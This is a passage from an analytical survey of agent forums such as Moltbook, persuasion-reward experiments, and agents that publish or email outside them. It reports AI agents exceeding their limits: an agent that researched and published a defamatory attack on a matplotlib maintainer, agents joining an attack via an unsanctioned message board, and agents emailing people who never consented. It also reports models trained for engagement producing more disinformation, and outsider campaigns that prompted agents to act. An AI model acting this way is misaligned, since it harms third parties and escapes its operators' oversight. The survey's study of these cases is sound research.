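The summaries of the socialization study by Li and colleagues and the MoltNet study conflict, but most of their measurements don't. Li and colleagues tested whether the content of posts moved towards what had earned votes. The MoltNet team measured how much agents posted after a success and how far they strayed from their profiles. The findings could both be correct, because an agent could post more often, on subjects unrelated to its profile, without imitating its popular posts.

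The dates also matter, because the socialization data end on 8 February, the day before the largest burst of token posts, while the MoltNet data include the burst. The socialization data also exclude any post that appeared more than 1,000 times without variation. Token posts make up 57% of the MoltNet total.

The studies' questions overlap most on whether votes shape what agents write. The socialization study has the stronger design because it compares its result with shuffled votes, so its evidence for little measurable effect is more convincing than the MoltNet evidence for a strong response.

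Both studies used the same small program to compare the meanings of texts, so neither measured opinion itself. Texts about the same subject tend to get high similarity scores even when their authors disagree. Usman and Williamson had this problem in an early experiment on misinformation, where similarity scores did not distinguish endorsing a claim from rebutting it. Two LLM judges did little better, agreeing on only 43.6% of labels. An agent that opposed AI regulation one week and supported it the next might look almost unchanged in either Moltbook study.

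### Replies that go one way

Both formulas assume that agents hear one another repeatedly, and the depth of their conversations is some evidence of whether they do. *The Anatomy of the Moltbook Social Graph* (Holtz, 2026) examined the site's first three and a half days and found that 93.5% of comments received no reply. Counting a direct comment on a post as depth 1, the average depth was 1.07 and the maximum was 5.

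Zerhoudi and colleagues found that, over 40 days, 85.6% of threads with comments had only direct comments on the post, and 91.4% of authors never commented in their own threads. In 39.5% of the threads, a single agent other than the author wrote more than half of the comments.

Reciprocity was low too. Holtz found that in the first days, when one agent had replied to another, the second had also replied to the first 19.7% of the time. Over the full 40 days the figure was 3.3%, and Feng and colleagues report 2.9%. Studies of human platforms report figures from 22% to about 70%. Reciprocity among the agents probably fell because the platform grew. With only about 6,000 active accounts, two agents could easily meet again, but that became less likely as thousands more arrived and some accounts began commenting in bulk.

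Such a network suits broadcasting better than debate. Readers can still take up an idea without replying, but repetition on Moltbook often came from copying. In Holtz's data, 34.1% of messages were exact duplicates, and seven texts made up 16.1% of everything posted. Like the slogan flood of 31 January, these copies aren't evidence that a view is spreading.

Hostility seemed to carry over from posts to their comments. Feng and colleagues found conflict in 13.7% of comments under hostile posts and 3.6% of comments under other posts. The hostile posts may have provoked the comments, or the subject may have provoked both. Most hostile comments received no reply, so few of these disputes grew.

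### Acting without being persuaded

An agent can act on a message without adopting any view. It may open a link because a post describes it as useful, or run a command because the command looks like part of its task. For many kinds of destructive content, one such action is enough to do harm. A thief who wants an access key, for example, only needs the agent to send it once, whatever the agent believes afterward.

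The token posts show how quickly an action can spread when posting directly earns a reward. Li and colleagues saw thousands of these posts appear but found no sign of agents adopting one another's ideas. The totals count posts, so they don't show how many agents took part.

Moltbook's instruction files have a much clearer effect on how agents behave than anything the agents write to each other. Zerhoudi and colleagues traced six changes to those files. Posting limits and content filters changed behavior immediately. Advice such as staying on topic had no visible effect unless the site made it a step in the checklist that agents carry out on each visit.

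Outsiders can also prompt agents to act. The security company Zenity ran a deliberately harmless campaign and got responses from more than 1,000 agent endpoints, the network addresses where agents can be reached. This is stronger evidence than a count of malicious posts because it records what happened after agents received a message. It doesn't show that the agents changed their views or that they would have obeyed a harmful request.

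Agents can also draw one another into acting together. In August 2026, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, reported that agents in a test had used an unsanctioned message board and that many had joined an attack.

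## What votes, ranking and money reward

Votes, rankings and payments can make a view dominate a forum's front page by favouring posts that express it, even if no agent has persuaded another. These rewards can also shape what agents write next, but the evidence for that comes mostly from experiments with simulated audiences.

### Amplification without learning

Many agents write posts, and other agents see some of these early on. Votes from these early readers move a few posts up the feed, where more agents see them. Some posts also earn their authors money. Authors or their operators may then repeat what worked.

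Selection can make alarmist posts more prominent even if no author changes what they write, as an invented example shows. Suppose 50 of 1,000 posts are alarmist, and each of these has a 10% chance of reaching the front page, while every other post has a 1% chance. On average, the front page will have 5 alarmist posts and 9.5 others, which raises the alarmist share from 5% to 34%. If operators then have their agents write the next 1,000 posts in the same proportions as that front page, alarmist posts will make up about 84% of the next front page.

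Agents can repeat what gets rewarded even if the underlying model doesn't learn. An operator can rewrite a persona file or start more copies of a successful agent, and an agent can save a note about what worked. If operators switch off the agents that nobody notices, the successful ones will make up more of the site. The underlying model changes only if someone trains it on the results.

Neither the socialization study by Li and colleagues nor the MoltNet study gave good evidence that agents on Moltbook repeat what earns votes.

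### Copying what is visible

Agents may also follow a post or page just because they see it. In *Copying explains the collective behavior of AI agents in the wild*, De Marzo, Alboré and Garcia (2026) studied agents that OpenAI was testing on timed questions in June 2026. The agents discovered that they could edit a small public wiki and used it to pass answers to one another, though nobody had asked them to cooperate. The wiki had no votes, and its only site-wide list showed the latest edits.

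When agents added to an existing page, their chance of choosing a given page was roughly proportional to its share of the last 100 edits. Pages with ten recent edits were about eight times as likely to be chosen as pages with one and a similar number of earlier writers. Having more earlier writers made little difference beyond the first few when pages had similar numbers of recent edits.

The researchers then simulated agents that started a new page 26% of the time and otherwise picked a random line from the last 100 edits. These agents had no preferences and could not learn. Even so, 2.8% of their pages attracted at least 20 writers, compared with 3.1% of the real pages. Each edit put a page back at the top of the list, where the next agent was likely to find it.

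The real agents may have been more selective than those in the simulation. Groups of them received the same questions at about the same time, so a recently edited page was often also the most useful. The simulation shows that attention can concentrate without anyone judging quality, but it doesn't prove that the real agents ignored quality.

*Collaborative Spatial Learning with Multi-LLM Agents in Networked Social Experiments* (2026) gives evidence that LLM agents copy one another without much regard to success. Groups searched for a high-scoring location and could copy one another's guesses. LLM agents copied more than people did, but the correlation between how much an agent copied and how well it scored was only 0.25, compared with 0.87 to 0.90 for two conventional search algorithms.

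### A few accounts get nearly all the votes

*Let There Be Claws* (Price, AlMuhanna and colleagues, 2026) measured inequality in Moltbook's first twelve days with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when every account has the same amount and approaches 1 when one account has everything. The coefficient was 0.601 for posts written and 0.992 for upvotes received. The top 1% of accounts received 97.0% of the upvotes. The mean was 441 upvotes per account, and the median was 9.

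These figures describe the site's vote counters, which may not show how many agents approved of a post. One post had 886,840 upvotes, almost five times the number of agents that wrote anything on Moltbook in its first eight months. Most of those votes must have come from accounts that never wrote anything or that voted more than once. But such cases do not explain all of the inequality, since the coefficient was still 0.786 without the top 1% of accounts.

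Accounts that arrived early did far better. The earliest quarter received an average of 1,692 upvotes each (median 21), and the latest quarter received 1.9 (median 1). Price and colleagues did not correct for the shorter time that late arrivals had to collect votes. The shorter time is unlikely to explain the whole gap, because two thirds of the accounts that posted did so only once, and posts seem to collect votes quickly. De Marzo, Marin and Garcia later tracked about 757,000 posts for at least three days and found that 99.4% of their three-day upvotes came within the first 24 hours. A likelier explanation is that the site grew so fast that early posts had much less competition.

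Comments are concentrated too, but much of that concentration comes from bots flooding posts with repetitive comments. De Marzo, Marin and Garcia identified 33,578 flooded posts, 0.8% of the total, which held about 10 million comments, roughly half of all those collected. The 112,796 comments under the early warning about a skill that stole access keys are therefore weak evidence that many agents cared about the warning.

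With the flooded posts removed, a few discussions still drew far more comments than the rest, but very large ones were somewhat rarer than on Reddit. Extreme differences in attention are normal on human platforms, so they don't need an explanation specific to AI.

### Comments grow faster than upvotes

A clearer difference from human behaviour lies in how upvotes relate to the size of a discussion. In the version of their paper revised in October 2026, De Marzo, Marin and Garcia found that on Moltbook:

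average upvotes ∝ (number of comments)^0.79

A post with ten times as many comments as another has about six times as many upvotes, and one with a hundred times as many comments has about 38 times as many upvotes. On Reddit, upvotes grow roughly in proportion to comments (the exponent is close to 1).

The researchers tested and rejected four explanations:

- **Downvotes.** Large discussions might attract more disapproval, but downvotes were only 0.31% of 13.5 million votes, and their share did not rise with discussion size.
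- **The author's standing.** Agents might vote for well-known authors whatever the discussion, but the exponent stayed below 1 among authors with similar karma or follower counts.
- **Timing.** Comments might keep arriving after votes have stopped, but comparing posts at the same age gave an exponent of about 0.67.
- **Argument.** Disputes might draw replies without approval, but threads with more agreement than disagreement had a slightly lower exponent, not a higher one.

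Repeated commenting is another possible cause, since an account can comment many times on a post but should be able to vote for it only once. The researchers' spam filter removed threads with fewer than one account for every five comments, so a thread averaging almost five comments per account could stay in the data. Repeated commenting would explain the gap with Reddit only if it is more common in long threads on Moltbook than in those on Reddit.

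A long discussion is a poorer sign of approval on Moltbook than on Reddit. Votes also do little to push bad posts down, because agents rarely downvote. Only 1.3% of the posts with comments had received any downvotes.

### Tokens for posting

Votes reward posts that others notice, whereas a token system that outside developers introduced on Moltbook rewards posting itself, even if nobody reads the post. An agent posts a short line of structured text that requests, for example, 100 units of a crypto token. A program outside Moltbook reads the line and credits the agent. If the agent has linked a wallet, it can later claim the tokens on a blockchain.

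In *The Platform Is Mostly Not a Platform*, Ayan (2026) classified 62.8% of 2.19 million posts from the site's first two months as token operations, such as claims and wallet registrations.

| | Token posts | Other posts |
|---|---|---|
| Share of posts | 62.8% | 37.2% |
| Share of comments | 16.3% | 83.7% |
| Posts with any comment | 8.2% | 61.3% |
| Comments per post | 1.33 | 11.54 |

The token system greatly inflates the number of posts but accounts for only about a sixth of the apparent discussion. Flooding inflates the comment count more than the token system does. Ayan found that 3,504 posts, 0.16% of the total, received 52.8% of all comments, most of them short, formulaic replies from a few bots.

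Ayan argues that token posts made conversation on the site look shallower than it was. This is true of the share of posts that received comments, but two-way exchange was rare even with token posts excluded. Only 2.7% of the links from commenters to authors were mutual.

Fewer than 4% of agents wrote both ordinary posts and token posts. Of those that did and were active for at least a week, 59% moved towards ordinary posts over time and 19% towards token posts. Operators may have changed their agents' instructions when tokens became less attractive. If so, money affected what agents wrote through the operators' decisions rather than anything the agents learned.

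### Training models to win over an audience

El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, tested what happens when a model learns from its audience. They trained two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, to sell products, campaign for election and post about the news.

In the news task, a model read an article and wrote two posts about it. GPT-4o-mini simulated twenty readers with different biographies, who each commented on the posts and picked a favourite. El and Zou trained the model to produce the post that most readers preferred. In a second version, the model also learned to predict the readers' comments. The trained models then competed with the originals on 1,024 new articles, and GPT-4o checked the posts for disinformation.

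The best-known result is a 7.5% gain in engagement alongside a 188.6% rise in disinformation. The gain means readers preferred the trained model's posts 57.5% of the time, where 50% would be a tie. The share of posts with disinformation rose from 1.66% to 4.79%, even though the models had instructions to stay truthful. In one case, an article reported at least 78 deaths in a bombing, and the trained model wrote that 80 people had died.

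That result comes from one model and one training method. El and Zou repeated the experiment with readers described only by traits such as age, sex and income. The table gives the relative change in disinformation for both kinds of reader, and the win rate for readers with biographies.

| Model | Trained on | Win rate | Change, readers with biographies | Change, readers with demographic profiles |
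|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | Preferred posts | 55.4% | +139% | −12% |
| Qwen | Preferred posts and comments | 57.5% | +189% | +77% |
| Llama | Preferred posts | 52.8% | −15% | −25% |
| Llama | Preferred posts and comments | 52.4% | −29% | −3% |

Disinformation fell in five of the eight comparisons, even though the trained models became more popular in all eight. Competing for attention therefore doesn't always make a model less truthful. But populist rhetoric in campaign messages and false claims about products increased in every comparison, though some of the increases were small.

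The rates are uncertain. A manual check of ten news posts that GPT-4o had labeled free of disinformation found some in one of them. Ten posts are too few to estimate how much GPT-4o missed, but if about one in ten of all the news posts it cleared contained disinformation, it missed more cases than it found.

It is also unclear how well the simulated readers represent people. El and Zou compared them with real people only on product descriptions, using the Llama model, and not on campaign messages or news posts. People preferred the trained model's version in 520 of 925 cases, or 56.2%, close to the 55.9% in the simulation. This is good evidence for sales, but real readers of campaign messages or news may know enough to reject an invented detail, whereas the simulated readers saw only the competing posts. The results also changed considerably when the simulated readers had demographic profiles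 instead of biographies.

The objection is weaker for an agent forum, where the audience consists largely of language models. El and Zou make a similar point about markets in which one agent sells to another. But Moltbook's agents have different models and instructions from the simulated readers, and there is no evidence that operators train models on Moltbook votes. An operator could get part of the effect without training a model, by having an agent write several versions of a post and publishing the one that a simulated audience likes best.

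### Echo chambers in a simple network

Destructive patterns might also arise from the way a network grows, even if no model learns to please an audience. Larooij and Törnberg (2025), in *Can We Fix Social Media?*, built a network of 500 simulated users, with personas drawn from a survey of American voters. At each of 10,000 steps, one user, controlled by GPT-4o-mini, could post about a news item, repost something or follow someone.

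The users formed echo chambers, with only about 8% of follower links crossing political groups. A tenth of the users had 75 to 80% of the followers, and a tenth of the posts received 90% of the reposts. More partisan users had slightly more followers, but the correlation averaged 0.11 and was close to zero in one of the five runs.

Larooij and Törnberg conclude that these problems can arise without recommendation algorithms, but their basic network did include a simple form of ranking. Each user saw five posts from accounts they followed and five from other accounts. Posts with many reposts were more likely to be among the five from other accounts.

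They then tried six changes, most of them more extreme than a real platform would be likely to adopt:

| Change | What improved | What worsened or stayed the same |
|---|---|---|
| Show the newest posts from strangers | Attention became much more equal | Partisan users gained more influence |
| Favour posts with few reposts | Attention became somewhat more equal | Echo chambers and partisan influence stayed the same |
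| Show more posts from political opponents | Very little | Users still engaged mainly with their own side |
| Favour posts that score high on empathy and reasoning | Partisan users lost influence, and links across groups rose to about 13% | Attention became slightly more concentrated |
| Hide follower and repost counts | Very little | Users followed and reposted more |
| Hide biographies | Very little | Attention became slightly more concentrated |

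Replacing the simple ranking with a feed of the newest posts cut the Gini coefficient for followers from 0.83 to 0.51, so the ranking caused much of the inequality. The echo chambers remained, which is better support for the claim that they can form without an algorithm.

A common objection to such experiments is that the agents may just be repeating patterns from their training data, which includes a great deal of partisan argument and many descriptions of echo chambers. A model told to play a committed Republican may follow other Republicans because such characters do so in that text. The echo chamber would then come from how the model portrays partisans rather than from the design of the network. Larooij and Törnberg acknowledge that their agents may carry such biases. They found the same general patterns with Llama and DeepSeek models, but these models could share the same biases because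 companies train their models on overlapping text.

The reply is stronger against the echo chambers than against the unequal attention. In the wiki study by De Marzo and colleagues, simulated agents that used no language model still concentrated on a few pages. The reply also matters less for predicting what real agents will do, since they have the same training. But most real agents are not instructed to act as Republicans or Democrats, so a forum of them would not necessarily split along party lines.

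### When the same rewards favour constructive posts

None of these rewards inherently favours destructive posts. The outcome depends on what gives a post its advantage. If the alarmist posts in the invented example were tested software repairs instead, the same arithmetic would fill the front page with repairs.

Constructive posts do better when readers can check claims before rewarding them. In El and Zou's experiment, readers did not have the article, so they did not penalize the trained model for inventing a death toll. Agents that test a repair before voting for it reward whether it works rather than how confidently it is described. The search algorithms in *Collaborative Spatial Learning with Multi-LLM Agents in Networked Social Experiments* suggest that copying can accompany success, but LLM agents may need explicit instructions to compare results before they copy.

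A ranking can also favour constructive qualities directly. Ranking posts by scores for empathy and reasoning was the only one of the six changes that clearly reduced partisan influence. The gain was modest, and about 87% of links still stayed within a political group. The experiment tested only which posts a ranking shows, so it did not measure whether authors would learn to write better ones. Once authors know the scores matter, some will probably write posts that sound empathetic and reasoned but are misleading.

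Speed also helps constructive posts if accurate information arrives first. On the wiki, agents tended to copy the wording already on a page, so an early writer could set the form for later ones. An early answer could spread the same way, whether it was correct or not.

Payments favour constructive work only if they depend on the result. Moltbook's token system paid for each valid post, and operators responded by producing well over a million posts. A bounty for security faults would give agents a reason to look for them, provided that someone other than the agent reporting a fault confirms it.

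## Blogs and personas that agents publish

A post on Moltbook collects nearly all its votes within a day, and then newer posts replace it. A blog post or a personal account keeps its address, so people can link to it long afterwards. In four cases from 2024 to 2026, machine-written text reached readers well outside agent forums. A lasting address helped in some cases, but people did much of the spreading in all four.

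### Infinite Backrooms and Truth Terminal

In March 2024 the researcher Andy Ayrey announced Infinite Backrooms, a website with excerpts from an unending conversation between two Claude models, according to Delphi Digital's *I have galloped into the infinite abyss upon a $GOAT*. The models talked at length about the meaning of existence. More than a year later, Anthropic reported that paired copies of Claude tend to drift towards such themes.

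Ayrey then trained another model on these conversations, a research paper and material from the darker parts of the internet. The model got its character from this training rather than from a persona file. Ayrey gave it an account on X, Truth Terminal, whose launch Blockworks' *Preaching the Goatse gospel* dates to 17 June. By early July the bot was posting about a "goatse singularity", a mock prophecy named after an obscene image from the early web. It also claimed to be sentient and accused Ayrey of having an affair.

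The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen posted "FREE @truth_terminal" and sent about $50,000 in bitcoin to a wallet address the bot had tweeted. Three months later, on 10 October, somebody launched a crypto token called GOAT on Pump.fun, a site where anyone can issue one. Truth Terminal endorsed the token.

Many people believed that the bot had created the token. Ayrey denied this. According to DL News, he said that "someone else did" and tagged the bot, which then endorsed the token. One X post had said that the experiment "spawned" a crypto worth $150 million. Readers apparently misunderstood the post and spread the story that a chatbot had its own coin, and the token doubled in value by the end of that day. In *Truth Terminal* (2024), a podcast summary from their investment firm, Horowitz and Andreessen suggest that the bitcoin grant led to GOAT by sparking the bot's ambition to launch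 a token. They also say that an anonymous developer made the token, so the grant's role is unclear.

Reports from that October value GOAT at anything from $150 million to $450 million, mostly because the price was moving so fast. These figures multiply the latest price by the number of tokens, so they don't show how much money buyers put in or could have taken out. The bot's own wallet came to hold more than $500,000 in crypto, according to Blockworks' *An absurdist AI bot sparked a viral memecoin. Welcome to the future?*

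It is still unclear how much Truth Terminal did alone. Horowitz and Andreessen call it autonomous, but Protos' *Marc Andreessen gave an AI agent $50,000 of bitcoin* reports that Ayrey has admitted it runs semi-autonomously and often relies on human discretion. Ayrey ran the bot, so his description deserves more weight. Readers therefore can't tell which posts a person influenced, and the endorsement may be one of them. The endorsement's effect on GOAT's price is also uncertain. GOAT was one of millions of such tokens, and buyers were responding to a false story about its origin as well as to the bot.

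### The agent that attacked a software maintainer

In February 2026 an OpenClaw agent called MJ Rathbun proposed a small speed improvement to matplotlib, a Python library for drawing charts. Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer, closed the proposal. In *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, Shambaugh (2026) explains that the project requires a person who understands the change to vouch for any new code. He had also reserved this task for beginners. Writing it up and measuring the gain had taken him longer than making the change himself would have, and he saw no point in doing that work for an agent.

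The agent responded by posting an attack on Shambaugh, about 1,100 words long, to its own website. *Two Hours of War* (Rathbun, 2026), a second post under the agent's name, describes how it did this. The agent looked up Shambaugh's profile and past work on GitHub, where matplotlib keeps its code, and found that the project had accepted at least seven of his performance changes. It compared one of them, a 25% speed-up, with its own 36% speed-up and called the difference hypocrisy. Then it published the attack and linked to it under the closed proposal. The lessons it listed included "Research is weaponizable" and that blog posts create permanent documentation.

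The post correctly complained that Shambaugh had rejected the code without reviewing it, because an agent had submitted it. But it also claimed that he acted out of prejudice, insecurity and a wish to protect his "little fiefdom", and Shambaugh says it presented invented details as fact. The maintainers later decided that the improvement depended too much on the particular machine to be worth having, so they would have rejected it whoever had submitted it.

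The agent's operator wanted progress reports, so they told it to build a website and write often about its work, which saved them from reading messages. The blog was meant mainly for the operator, but it was public, and the set-up didn't require the agent to wait for approval before publishing.

### Who decided on the attack

The operator came forward anonymously six days later. In a statement that Shambaugh reproduces at length, the operator denied ordering the attack or reading it before publication. They called the project a "social experiment" and said their messages to the agent were usually five to ten words long, such as "respond how you want" and "you respond, dont ask me". After the agent reported the angry reaction, the operator told it to "act more professional". The agent apologised, but the attack stayed online, and the operator kept the agent running for six days. The Decoder's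 *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer* quotes the operator's apology to Shambaugh, which applied only if he had been personally harmed.

The operator also released the agent's persona file, which described the agent as a "scientific programming God" instead of the default "becoming someone". The file included instructions not to let "humans or AI bully or intimidate you" and "Don't be an asshole". Shambaugh finds the file remarkable mainly for being so ordinary, since it contains none of the elaborate tricks people use to get around a model's safety training.

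He considers three explanations and gives rough odds for each:

- **The agent acted without direction (75%).** Either the operator had written a combative persona, or the agent had edited its own file until it became combative. The operator did not know when some of the lines had appeared, and said that the agent had spent time on Moltbook early on.
- **The operator ordered or approved the attack (20%).** The operator is anonymous, could send instructions at any time, and may have made up the statement and the persona file.
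- **No agent was involved (5%).** A person wrote the post or got a chatbot to write it.

The evidence against the last explanation is strong. With a reader's help, Shambaugh compiled GitHub records showing that the account worked at regular intervals, day and night, for 59 hours. The attack appeared about eight hours into that run. The research and the long posts came too quickly for a person to have produced them by hand. Shambaugh's case for a human impostor relies partly on Li's 54% estimate for Moltbook, which is too unreliable to add much support.

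The evidence that nobody asked for the attack is much weaker. A short message telling the agent to answer Shambaugh on its blog would have left the same record on GitHub. The agent wrote in a comment that its operator gave guidance only after the incident, but it also claimed there that it had deployed itself, so its account is unreliable.

Even by the operator's account, the agent had standing permission to respond as it liked, though that doesn't settle whether the operator is legally liable. The attack shows at most how one model behaved with a combative persona and little supervision. It is not clear which model wrote the post, because the operator switched between models from several companies. Testing how much the persona file contributed would require running the same file through many rejections, with and without the combative lines, and counting the attacks.

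### Readers and false quotations

Shambaugh published his account on 12 February. Willison (2026), a software developer with a well-known blog, linked to it the same day, and it spread through the programmers' forum Hacker News and then the press. Most people therefore probably learned about the attack from humans who were criticising or discussing it. Within an hour or two after the account became popular on Hacker News, somebody launched a crypto token called RATHBUN. Shambaugh thought this was probably an outsider hoping to profit.

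Shambaugh estimates that about a quarter of the comments he saw took the agent's side, generally where people had linked directly to the agent's blog rather than to his own account of events. He attributes this to the post's emotional writing. He may be right, but this is the impression of one of the people involved. Commenters who already disliked the project's policy may have been more likely to share the agent's version, and some commenters may have thought that good code should be accepted from anyone.

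On 13 February the technology site Ars Technica published an article about the attack that quoted Shambaugh as saying things he had never said or written. 404 Media's *Ars Technica Pulls Article With AI Fabricated Quotes About AI Generated Article* reports that Benj Edwards, one of the article's two writers, took responsibility. He said he had been ill and in a hurry, and had mistaken ChatGPT's paraphrase of Shambaugh's blog for Shambaugh's own words. Ars Technica withdrew the article the same day, and its editor later apologised.

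These quotations came from a journalist's careless use of a different AI tool, not from MJ Rathbun, and they reached readers because a trusted publication printed them. The publication could correct them because it had a named editor and a reputation to protect. Shambaugh sees this as accountability working, in contrast to the case of the agent, whose operator he could not trace. But he objected to the wording of the retraction, because some readers took it to mean that the attack itself had never happened.

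### Personas that people pass on

Ayrey and the operator of Rathbun each gave a model its own account. Lopez's *The Rise of Parasitic AI*, posted on the forum LessWrong in September 2025, describes chatbot personas that spread without accounts of their own. A user has long, intense conversations with a chatbot, which takes on a mystical character with a name and a mission. The user then posts the character's manifestos on Reddit or elsewhere. Lopez calls these characters "Spiral Personas", after a symbol they often use, and calls a user and persona together a "dyad".

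Some posts are meant for other chatbots. These include "seeds" and "spores", texts that a reader can paste into a new conversation to bring out a similar persona. This doesn't require an agent, because a person decides each time whether to copy the text and where to post it.

Lopez uses the word "parasitic" because personas that get their users to spread them will become more common than those that don't. This could happen without any persona planning it. Suppose four readers try each seed, and one of them posts a new seed. The number of new seeds then stays the same each round. If a variant gets two of the four to post, the number doubles each round, and one seed leads to 1,024 new ones in the tenth. If only one reader in eight posts, the seeds soon die out. Anyone who searches Reddit later will mostly find the variant that was best at getting people to post it.

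Similar personas could also appear without copying. Many people use the same few chatbots, and a model that tends to talk about spirals and awakening will do so with users who have never seen a seed. Claude Opus 4 filled some conversations with spiral emoji when no person took part. To show that the texts reproduce, a researcher would have to trace particular wording from one user's post into another user's chat and then into a new post, which is difficult because most chats are private.

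*Persona Parasitology*, a later essay, notes that talk of parasites had been mostly descriptive and considers what the comparison would predict. If it holds, for instance, a persona that leaves its user too unwell to post should spread less than a milder one. But users can keep a persona going for their own reasons. Lopez's post invited people in unhealthy relationships with a chatbot to submit the persona for an archive, and raised the possibility of running the archived personas together as a community.

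Nobody knows how common this is. CivAI's *Parasitic AI*, a first-person account of the same kind of search, mentions going through "hundreds if not thousands" of Reddit accounts. This shows that the practice exists, but we can't estimate the share of users involved from a search for people who post on behalf of chatbots. ChatGPT alone had hundreds of millions of users in 2025, and if 5,000 out of 500 million were involved, that would be one in 100,000. The true number could be higher, because people who keep their persona private leave no posts to find.

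The apparent risk factors have the same weakness. Heavy use of psychedelics or cannabis, mental illness and an interest in mysticism seemed to be the strongest predictors. But people who discuss these things openly may also be more willing to post a chatbot's manifesto, which would make them easier to find. *On Lopez's "The Rise of Parasitic AI"* (2026), a critical reply, praises the fieldwork and says nobody else had done it at that depth. The picture therefore depends heavily on one observer's search.

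### The AI Village

The AI Village is a much more open experiment. Sage, a US nonprofit, started it in April 2025 by giving four agents a computer each, a group chat and the goal of raising as much money for charity as they could. Sage changes the goal from time to time. The agents run for hours a day, keep public blogs and write to people outside the project.

At Christmas 2025 the agents were given the goal of doing random acts of kindness, and they sent hundreds of unsolicited messages of appreciation, according to *Rob Pike Angered by 'AI Slop' Spam Sent By Agent Experiment*. One went to Rob Pike, a programmer who helped to create the Plan 9 operating system and UTF-8, the standard way of storing text on the web. The email, which Willison quotes in part, praised those projects and Pike's books in detail and carried the name Claude Opus 4.5. Pike responded furiously in public, objecting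 partly to AI companies training their "monster" on his work without credit or payment. Another email went to William Kahan, a 92-year-old winner of the Turing Award, computing's highest honour.

That email would have scored as safe on a toxicity scale like the ones researchers used on Moltbook. It was unwelcome because a stranger's program had sent it to a person who had not agreed to take part in the experiment. Sage had set the broad goal, and the agents seem to have chosen the means. No good count exists of how many recipients were pleased, annoyed or indifferent. One famous man's anger doesn't show how the others reacted, and anger was much more likely than mild pleasure to reach the news.

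The project's openness meant that Willison could identify the organisation responsible. The email named the AI Village, gave its web address and warned that the agent's conversations were public. Shambaugh, by contrast, still does not know the name of the person behind MJ Rathbun. The published conversations also let outsiders study what agents do over weeks or months. Many followers instead learn about the agents from Sage's staff, who write digests and post highlights on X, or from a group of enthusiasts on the chat service Discord.

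### Agents' publications later in 2026

Well-documented blogs by agents are still scarce. The AI Times' *Launch Edition*, a newsletter from 2026, presents itself as the work of agents. Its articles include an attempt to win votes on Moltbook by manipulation, a description of the site's social hierarchy and a proposal for agents' unions. It also invites new writers. Nothing confirms who or what wrote these pieces, or that the newsletter has many readers.

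Agents may have trouble finding a place to publish. *AI Agents Are Now Emailing Me with Their Security Concerns*, by the security expert Bruce Schneier, reproduces a message apparently from an agent that had 24 hours to turn $4.75 into $10. It was not allowed to borrow its operator's identity or to deny being an AI if someone sincerely asked. According to the message, simple defences stopped it rather than identity checks. Tests meant to tell people from programs kept it off the newsletter service Substack and several social networks, and GitHub rejected it because of where its connection came from. Hacker News let it register but then hid its posts. The only evidence for this is the agent's own report. If it is accurate, the agent reached more people through Schneier, who chose to publish its email, than through any site it had tried to join.

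Other agents write directly to people they have found online. A developer at DB Pro, which makes database software, mentioned on Hacker News that two people had switched to his product from a rival's. Two agents then emailed him. One offered to do a job for a set price, and the other quoted his comment and asked about the discount on his website. Both emails said that an AI had sent them. He thought one was well targeted, but he disliked seeing a remark in a community discussion turned into a sales lead. Like MJ Rathbun, these agents used a person's public words or actions to write something aimed at that person, though their purpose was to sell.

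### What carried the texts further

Conversation between agents did little to spread any of these texts, though it may have shaped some of them. Truth Terminal's themes came from the Infinite Backrooms conversations, but they reached a large public through X, a famous investor and people trading a token. MJ Rathbun's operator guessed that Moltbook had made the agent's persona more combative, but there is no sign that other agents spread the attack. Texts meant for chatbots reached them because people pasted the texts in.

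Persistence mattered most in Shambaugh's case, where the attack stayed online after the agent had apologised and sympathetic readers could keep linking to it. A page that stays up can also end up in the material that AI systems search. The chatbot personas lasted because users saved the text and started again in a new chat. But a page can stay online without attracting readers, as The AI Times suggests.

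A public blog or account helped agents reach an audience but was not essential. The email to Pike went to a private inbox and became news only when he complained about it. The chatbot personas had no accounts, so their users posted for them.

Human relays are the only one of these factors present in all four cases, partly because of how the cases became known. Researchers and journalists hear about an agent's writing when people pass it on, so famous examples will nearly always involve human relays, whatever happens to lesser-known agents' writing. The timing within a case is slightly better evidence of whether relays matter. Truth Terminal had been posting for almost four months before the GOAT token appeared, and the token's huge valuations came only after people had begun to trade it and repeat the story of its origin. A fairer test would start with a list of blogs run by agents, including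 those that nobody mentions, and record where each one's readers came from.

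## Coordinated agents on human platforms and their effect on opinion

Truth Terminal and MJ Rathbun each posted under one name and reached a large audience only because people shared what they wrote. An operator with hundreds of accounts can instead have them share one another's posts, so that one client's view looks like the opinion of many strangers. Operators have already used AI models this way on X and Facebook, though most known campaigns don't seem to have spread far. In experiments, a single conversation with a model can noticeably change a person's opinion, but there is no good evidence yet that coordinated agents have changed the result of an election.

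### How a swarm differs from a botnet

Operators of older botnets had many accounts post much the same message on a schedule set by hand, hoping the platform's ranking would treat the message as popular.

Writing in *Science* in January 2026, Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy*, describe a possible successor. By the definition of Schroeder and colleagues, the agents in a malicious swarm:

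- keep lasting identities and memories
- work towards shared goals while varying their tone and content
- adjust to replies, engagement and signals from the platform as they go
- need little human oversight
- can operate on several platforms.

Suppose a company wants a town to reject a new bridge. A botnet might post "Vote no on the bridge" from 200 accounts. In a swarm of AI agents, one account might complain about traffic for months before mentioning the bridge, while another poses as a retired engineer with doubts about the cost. Both would answer questions, using different wording. This makes them harder to catch, because platforms usually find coordinated accounts by looking for activity too similar to be a coincidence.

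By this definition, the flood of slogans on Moltbook was an ordinary botnet, even though it happened on a site for AI agents.

### From many voices to a false consensus

Schroeder and colleagues argue that a swarm of AI agents can spread one story through many separate communities, with the agents liking and supporting one another's posts. This creates a synthetic consensus, a false impression that many people have reached the same view on their own, and readers then move towards that view.

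As in a vote among models, agreement is weaker evidence when the judgements are not independent. Suppose a reader thinks a claim is equally likely to be true or false, and that any stranger's judgement is right 60% of the time. If one stranger agrees with the claim, the odds that it is true become 1.5 to 1. If ten independent strangers agree, each multiplies the odds by 1.5, and the reader can be about 98% sure (odds of about 58 to 1). If one operator wrote all ten comments, the reader has heard at most one opinion and should be no more than 60% sure.

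The argument has several steps, and the evidence gets weaker towards the end:

| Step | Evidence |
|---|---|
| One operator runs many AI personas | Documented for a network of over 100 accounts |
| The agents coordinate with little direction | Simulations |
| Readers take them for real people | Studies in which readers rated AI-written falsehoods as more human-like than those people wrote |
| Apparent agreement changes opinions | Some experimental support, but not from swarms on real platforms |
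| Changed opinions affect elections or weaken institutions | A forecast |

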